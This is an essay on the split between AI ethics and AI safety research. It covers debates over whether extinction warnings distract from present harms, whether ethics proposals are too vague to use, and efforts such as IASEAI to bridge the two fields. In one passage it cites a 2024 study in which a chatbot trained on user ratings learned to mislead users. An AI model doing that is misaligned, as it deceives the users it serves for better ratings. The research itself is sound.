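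Some prominent safety advocates gave critics reason to think they considered present harms unimportant. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called superhuman AI "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination" when asked about risks that Gebru had raised.

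The separation predates these exchanges. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in Nature that fears about future AI could draw attention away from systems in use, and the 2019 hospital study cited no alignment research. The dispute may have made later collaboration harder, but Roytburg and Miller's main figures combine data from 2020 to 2025, so they do not show whether ties became rarer after 2023.

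### Whether extinction risk distracts from present harm

The most common criticism of safety research is that warnings about extinction draw money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because it postpones fairness until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Some critics also see a motive behind the warnings. An essay in Undark argues that AI developers give up less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by addressing the harms they already cause.

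Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that cigarette makers defended themselves by asking for more research on present harms, whereas AI companies do better by pointing to future ones. The article, published by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, cites events in Europe as support. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. These events are consistent with the argument, but they do not show that the statement changed her mind, because she could have wanted a weaker law for economic reasons.

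Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the charge into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates.
- It helps companies steer discussion toward the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet.

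These effects then supposedly distract from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for these claims. They argue that the success of ChatGPT explains the rise in investment more simply, and that tobacco and energy executives had great influence on policy even while playing down the dangers of their products. They also cite California's governor, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They concede some real trade-offs. For instance, a developer worried about discrimination might spend money removing bias from training data, which a developer worried about extinction might consider useless.

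Their examples show that politicians can still act on present harms, but not how much more politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter. Overall, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever items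 they had seen.

In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was well within chance. A rough calculation from the published p-value suggests that the third experiment's data rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points, so the earlier result was probably a fluke or an overestimate.

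The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make people stop caring about bias. But Nature's editors and other critics worried more about legislators, funders and companies than about newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

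Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret. Silva and Oduro found that safety research grew from 0.5% of conference papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics research. This growth distracted from ethics research only if the new safety researchers would otherwise have worked on ethics, and many might instead have worked on making models more capable. Silva and Oduro also examined the frameworks AI companies use to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Most set thresholds for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Companies may handle discrimination through other policies, but the frameworks show which harms can trigger the strongest response.

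The charge could keep the fields apart even if it is false, because ethics researchers who believe it have little reason to help safety researchers attract more attention.

### Whether ethics proposals are too vague to use

Safety researchers and engineers have their own complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. A developer who hears that a system should be just or inclusive may not know what to change in the model or its training, so ethics research that offers only such advice is of little use to an engineer.

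In the hospital case, Obermeyer and colleagues proposed a specific fix, a different label, which removed most of the disparity when they and the manufacturer tested it. Alignment researchers' proposals have often been less specific. For example, a developer cannot tell from "make the objective match human values" what to change.

The complaint is fairer where ethics researchers think the fault lies outside the model. If a court should not be predicting crime at all, no change to the loss function will help. A legislator can still ban the tool, so the proposal may be practical even though an engineer cannot carry it out. Technical researchers who judge proposals by whether they fit into a training pipeline tend to overlook this.

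Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results partly support the complaint. Among the confrontational, coexisting and bridging papers, 42% to 50% discussed discrimination as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% discussed ways to measure or reduce unfairness, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. People who write about both fields seem more inclined to mention discrimination than to work on it, although these differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

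### Disputes over power and values

Many ethics researchers object both to AI safety's priorities and to who sets them. Silva and Oduro argue that safety researchers decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias. Of the 2,182 safety papers they identified, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Their argument builds on work by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace much of the safety movement's thinking to eugenics. People who accept that history may see joint work as making ideas they oppose look respectable.

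Others consider such accounts unfair to most of the people involved. Johnson writes that most researchers on both sides mean well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that all safety researchers are longtermists and against dismissing ethics researchers as people who deny that AI is becoming more capable.

Part of the dispute is about facts. Tegmark's remark that other issues would cease to matter follows from a belief that extinction may be close. In 2024, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejected warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "very unlikely and speculative". A researcher who shares her estimate could care just as much about future people and still reasonably spend the money on reducing discrimination instead.

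New evidence can change such estimates. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2022 ethics paper as arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Many systems still fail at basic tasks, but the objection has weakened somewhat since Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that even a small chatbot, trained on ratings from simulated users, could learn to mislead them. Such evidence would narrow only part of the disagreement, because it doesn't settle who should choose an AI system's goals.

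### The case for staying apart

Separation has some advantages. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor more cooperation, but they accept that independent communities can follow their own lines of inquiry without weakening them through forced compromise. They add that confrontation can be useful because it exposes assumptions that might go unchallenged in a polite joint project. Disengagement can also protect researchers' funding from political fights.

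The history of proxy targets gives this argument some support. Fairness researchers concentrated on errors that differ between groups, while alignment researchers focused on what happens when a system optimizes very hard. Researchers in a single field with one agenda might have studied only one of these problems. A sociotechnical researcher in Bo and colleagues' study made a similar point about the present, saying that people should not expect fields to "flatten their differences completely".

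But researchers can keep different agendas and still read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that if researchers don't, one field may reinvent concepts and tools that the other already has, and problems that involve both fields may get no attention. One such problem, shown in research they cite, is that methods for reducing toxic language in models can bias those models against marginalized groups.

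Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in standard English and 11% of those in a minority dialect. If one harmless message in ten is in the dialect, the overall error rate for harmless messages is 2%. A safety team that looked at this rate and at the share of toxic messages caught could conclude that the filter worked well. A fairness team would find the disparity quickly, but might not test whether users can get around the filter.

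### Attempts to join the fields

One way to join the fields is to define AI safety more broadly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the view that any research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include the hospital study. They find this definition appealing but observe that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their field. Ethics researchers do not often use it either. Of the 254 papers focused on race that Silva and Oduro identified, only three described racial harm in terms of safety.

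*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) links the two agendas by arguing that present harms can make later catastrophes more likely or more severe. A feed that undermines trust in medical advice, for instance, could make a pandemic deadlier. The argument gives safety researchers a reason to care about feeds now, but it is less attractive to people who think that harm to a patient matters whether or not it contributes to a catastrophe.

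Some researchers have proposed a sociotechnical approach to safety, which examines a model together with the people and institutions around it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that these proposals may explain why coexistence is twice as common in safety papers as in ethics papers. They did not treat the approach as a separate category in their analysis because it is still unclear what the term covers and how the work differs from other safety research. Bo and colleagues worry about "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to make a technical study look more valid. They would prefer researchers to use human studies to answer questions that automated tests cannot.

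The most visible new institution is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose annual conference brings together researchers from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. Roytburg and Miller, who published their study in its proceedings in July 2026, praise the association but point out that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Researchers who spoke to Bo and colleagues liked the idea of such a venue but felt it leaned toward safety, and one said that attempts to bridge the two fields "didn't quite work this year".

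It is too early to say whether IASEAI will change how people work. Seventy-seven of the 93 researchers in the survey already identified with more than one area, so the conference may mostly attract people who were already willing to work across areas. A better test would be whether people who meet there later write papers together. Roytburg and Miller want organizers to encourage this with tracks that require technical and social scientists to co-author papers, and with reviewers from both fields.

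The two communities may find it easier to work on a shared problem than to merge. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model can pass only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and also treats groups fairly. Such tests would catch the faulty filter described above. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity is a joint account of what evaluations can and cannot establish, since researchers in both fields already doubt that many tests measure what they are meant to. Alignment researchers and critics of recommender systems first came together in a similar way. Both groups wanted to improve feeds, and they did not have to agree first on which of AI's dangers mattered most.
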